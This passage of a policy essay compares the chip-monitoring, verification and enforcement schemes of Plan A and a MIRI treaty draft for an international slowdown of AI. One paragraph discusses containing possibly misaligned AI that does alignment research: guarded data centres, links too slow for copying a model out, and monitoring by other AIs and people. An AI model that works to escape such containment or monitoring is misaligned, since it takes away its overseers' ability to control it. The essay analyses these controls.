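The monitoring would also spread beyond data centres. Alexander expects advanced AI to make economies more than double in size each year, which could start another arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started equal, and the American one grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties could watch. Inspectors there would see factories and new technologies as well as chips, which is much closer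 to the general access that states have usually refused.

The two plans also rest on different views of how to make AI safe. During its long pause, Plan A would use human-level AI to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Scher and colleagues, writing before Plan A appeared, considered it irresponsible to rely on automated alignment research, because the AI doing the research might be misaligned. Alexander replies that safety would depend on containment. The AIs would stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and other AIs and people would monitor them.

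### The charge of a surveillance state

Critics of Plan A called its rules for chips an "Orwellian dystopia". In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander compares the rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that sell them must register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also show that they are secure. Each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. These controls annoy doctors and patients and contribute to occasional shortages, but they have not made the United States a police state. Alexander expects similar rules for AI chips to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and to affect mainly a few large companies.

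Ordinary computers might eventually need rules too. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double from its present level, as it would by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan suggests tradable limits, chips redesigned so they cannot train AI, or both.

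From 2030, Plan A would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander concedes that this is a loss of freedom, though by then companies may have stopped giving away models that cost billions of dollars to train.

The comparison with medicines is a good answer to fears about ordinary citizens, but it doesn't address governments' likely worry about foreign control. The officials who inspect a Xanax factory work for the country it is in, and no foreign power can shut the factory down. The charge of surveillance also fits the MIRI draft better than Plan A. The draft's 16-chip limit would apply to any university department with three AI servers, and its research restrictions would have officials track individual scientists.

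### Free methods for a hidden project

If companies published their research, a secret project could use it too. Suppose a state has hidden 1.5% of the world's computing power, and published methods reduce the compute needed for a given model by a factor of three each year. In less than four years, the hidden project could train a model that would have needed all the world's compute at the start. It would still be behind the legal projects as long as they kept improving, but during the pause it would use their published methods to gain on them.

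Keeping the research secret might not help much, since a state that had hidden a data centre would probably also try to steal the methods. Secrecy would also restore the trade secrets that make companies resist inspection. Alexander thinks that modest measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but that stopping it might take interventions that seem authoritarian. The plan instead sets a deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal has to achieve its purpose within that time.

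### Idle computing and the danger of a faster race

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection, that chips would keep accumulating under the deal and both sides could use them to race for superintelligence if the deal collapsed. Forethought argues that this race would be much faster and more dangerous than one without Plan A. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. On those assumptions, a five-year pause would end with about 1,000 times as much compute, enough to make research about 32 times as fast.

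How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without a deal. Forethought observes that if extinction was already 99% likely, a faster race could hardly increase the danger. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have kept AI from rapidly improving itself, the accumulated chips could make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous.

As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the deal holds. If the risk is 10% without a deal and 50% after a collapse, the deal reduces overall risk only if its chance of collapse is below about 17%. If those risks are instead 75% and 90%, the deal reduces overall risk as long as its chance of collapse is below about 83%. Pessimists about AI can therefore reasonably support a fragile deal that optimists should reject. Alexander is not very confident that such deals last, and notes that the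 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

Plan A answers this problem with mutually assured compute destruction. If each side destroyed the chips that the other had gained since the deal began, they would be roughly back where they started. But the threat works only if a government that lost its own chips first could still destroy its rival's. The threat also becomes harder to carry out as economies come to depend on the chips. In the scenario, the American government pays every citizen a dividend tied to computing power, so halting the country's chips would also cut household incomes. A rival could exploit that dependence in a dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over Taiwan. Under Plan A, one government could halt the chips alone, whereas Baker and colleagues would require approval from several parties.

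Gan also tests whether the pause would last as long as Plan A requires. In an illustrative case, the gains from cooperation cover the cost of enough monitoring for only 18.9 months of the planned five years. If both countries carried out matched safety research that each could verify, the pause would last 25.5 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to start.

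Making the two countries more equal, as Plan A intends, leaves less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, if a country six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it could secretly catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A faster response helps, and a device that halts chips at once may be the fastest possible, but it would not stop chips at a hidden site. Gan's monitoring costs leave out the harm from exposed secrets, so the results may be too optimistic about inspection.

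### Whether either government would sign

According to Timewell (2026), the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 3 to 15%. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set politics and greed aside. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

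Alexander expects China to be interested because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be a gain. Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This is a strong objection to the kind of slowdown Amodei proposed in September, which would use tighter limits on chips to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). Salib and Goldstein's objection applies less to Plan A or the MIRI draft, since both would give up the American lead.

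Even an equal deal might not appeal to China. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* points out that China is narrowing the gap with the United States in models and adding power plants much faster. A ceiling on AI now would limit China just as these advantages began to matter.

Giving up the lead is a bigger obstacle in Washington. In September, according to The Korea Times, Trump said that efforts to slow AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" and could let China overtake the United States. A president who thinks this way will see an enforced tie as a defeat. Washington is therefore least likely to offer the terms most likely to appeal to Beijing.

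Salib proposes that the United States encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China. Washington could threaten to cut off more chips and chipmaking equipment, or restrict trade more widely. But China can retaliate. When Trump imposed steep tariffs in 2025, China stopped supplying rare earth minerals and magnets that American factories needed, and Washington scaled back its demands, according to The Business Times' *Trump's shrinking ambitions on China*. American AI companies also rely on Chinese components for their data centres, as Kyle Chan notes in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

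Pressure may also make an agreement harder to monitor. A government that signed under threat would have more reason to cheat, so its rival would want more inspectors. Throttling seems more promising as something to trade away, with Washington lifting restrictions in stages as China let inspectors in.

The United States could also slow down without a treaty. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if it could not follow American companies so closely. That lead might allow a short slowdown without inspectors, but not the decades-long halt that MIRI wants. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, they think someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause worldwide.

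Both groups are preparing for a crisis that changes governments' minds. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's view that big political changes happen in crises and favour whoever has a plan ready. Governments could adopt the MIRI draft in stages, starting with transparency measures. This is a sensible way to prepare, but governments would also have to fund the monitoring devices before the crisis, since waiting one or two years for them might be too long once it began.

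### What a rival would see, and what it could miss

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **What a rival would see** | Where AI chips are, whether they are training models, and who the leading researchers are | Where AI chips are, how companies train their models, and what happens in the special economic zones |
| **What could stay private** | The contents of existing models and customers' data, if inspectors can rule out training without reading them | Work in data centres that only serve customers |
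| **What monitors could miss** | Hidden sites, linked groups of small clusters, and research done on paper | Hidden sites, and dangerous models that run on little hardware |
| **Response to a violation** | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption by other means | Halting or destroying the rival's chips |

The MIRI draft requires more certainty about small clusters, but Plan A would probably expose more about AI development. Under the MIRI draft, monitors at most large sites only need to know that nobody is training a new model. Slow connections between groups of chips can help establish this without revealing the existing models. Plan A lets frontier training continue, and nobody yet has a practical way to check frontier training without exposing how it works. Publishing the research makes the auditors' task easier, but it reveals the secrets that more discreet methods are meant to protect.

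A hidden site, however, would matter more under the MIRI draft. In 90 days, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s could do a training run about 300 times the legal limit while everyone else's development was halted. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the same cluster would have about 0.05% of the world's computing power in 2029, and legal projects would be far ahead of it for years. A halt therefore needs a more thorough search for hidden chips than a managed slowdown does, especially if the halt is meant to last for decades.

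Military computing is a problem for both plans. Exempting the armed forces would leave an obvious place to do forbidden work. If the armed forces were included, the rival's inspectors would enter buildings where officers plan for war against the inspectors' country, and under Plan A the rival could switch off military computers.
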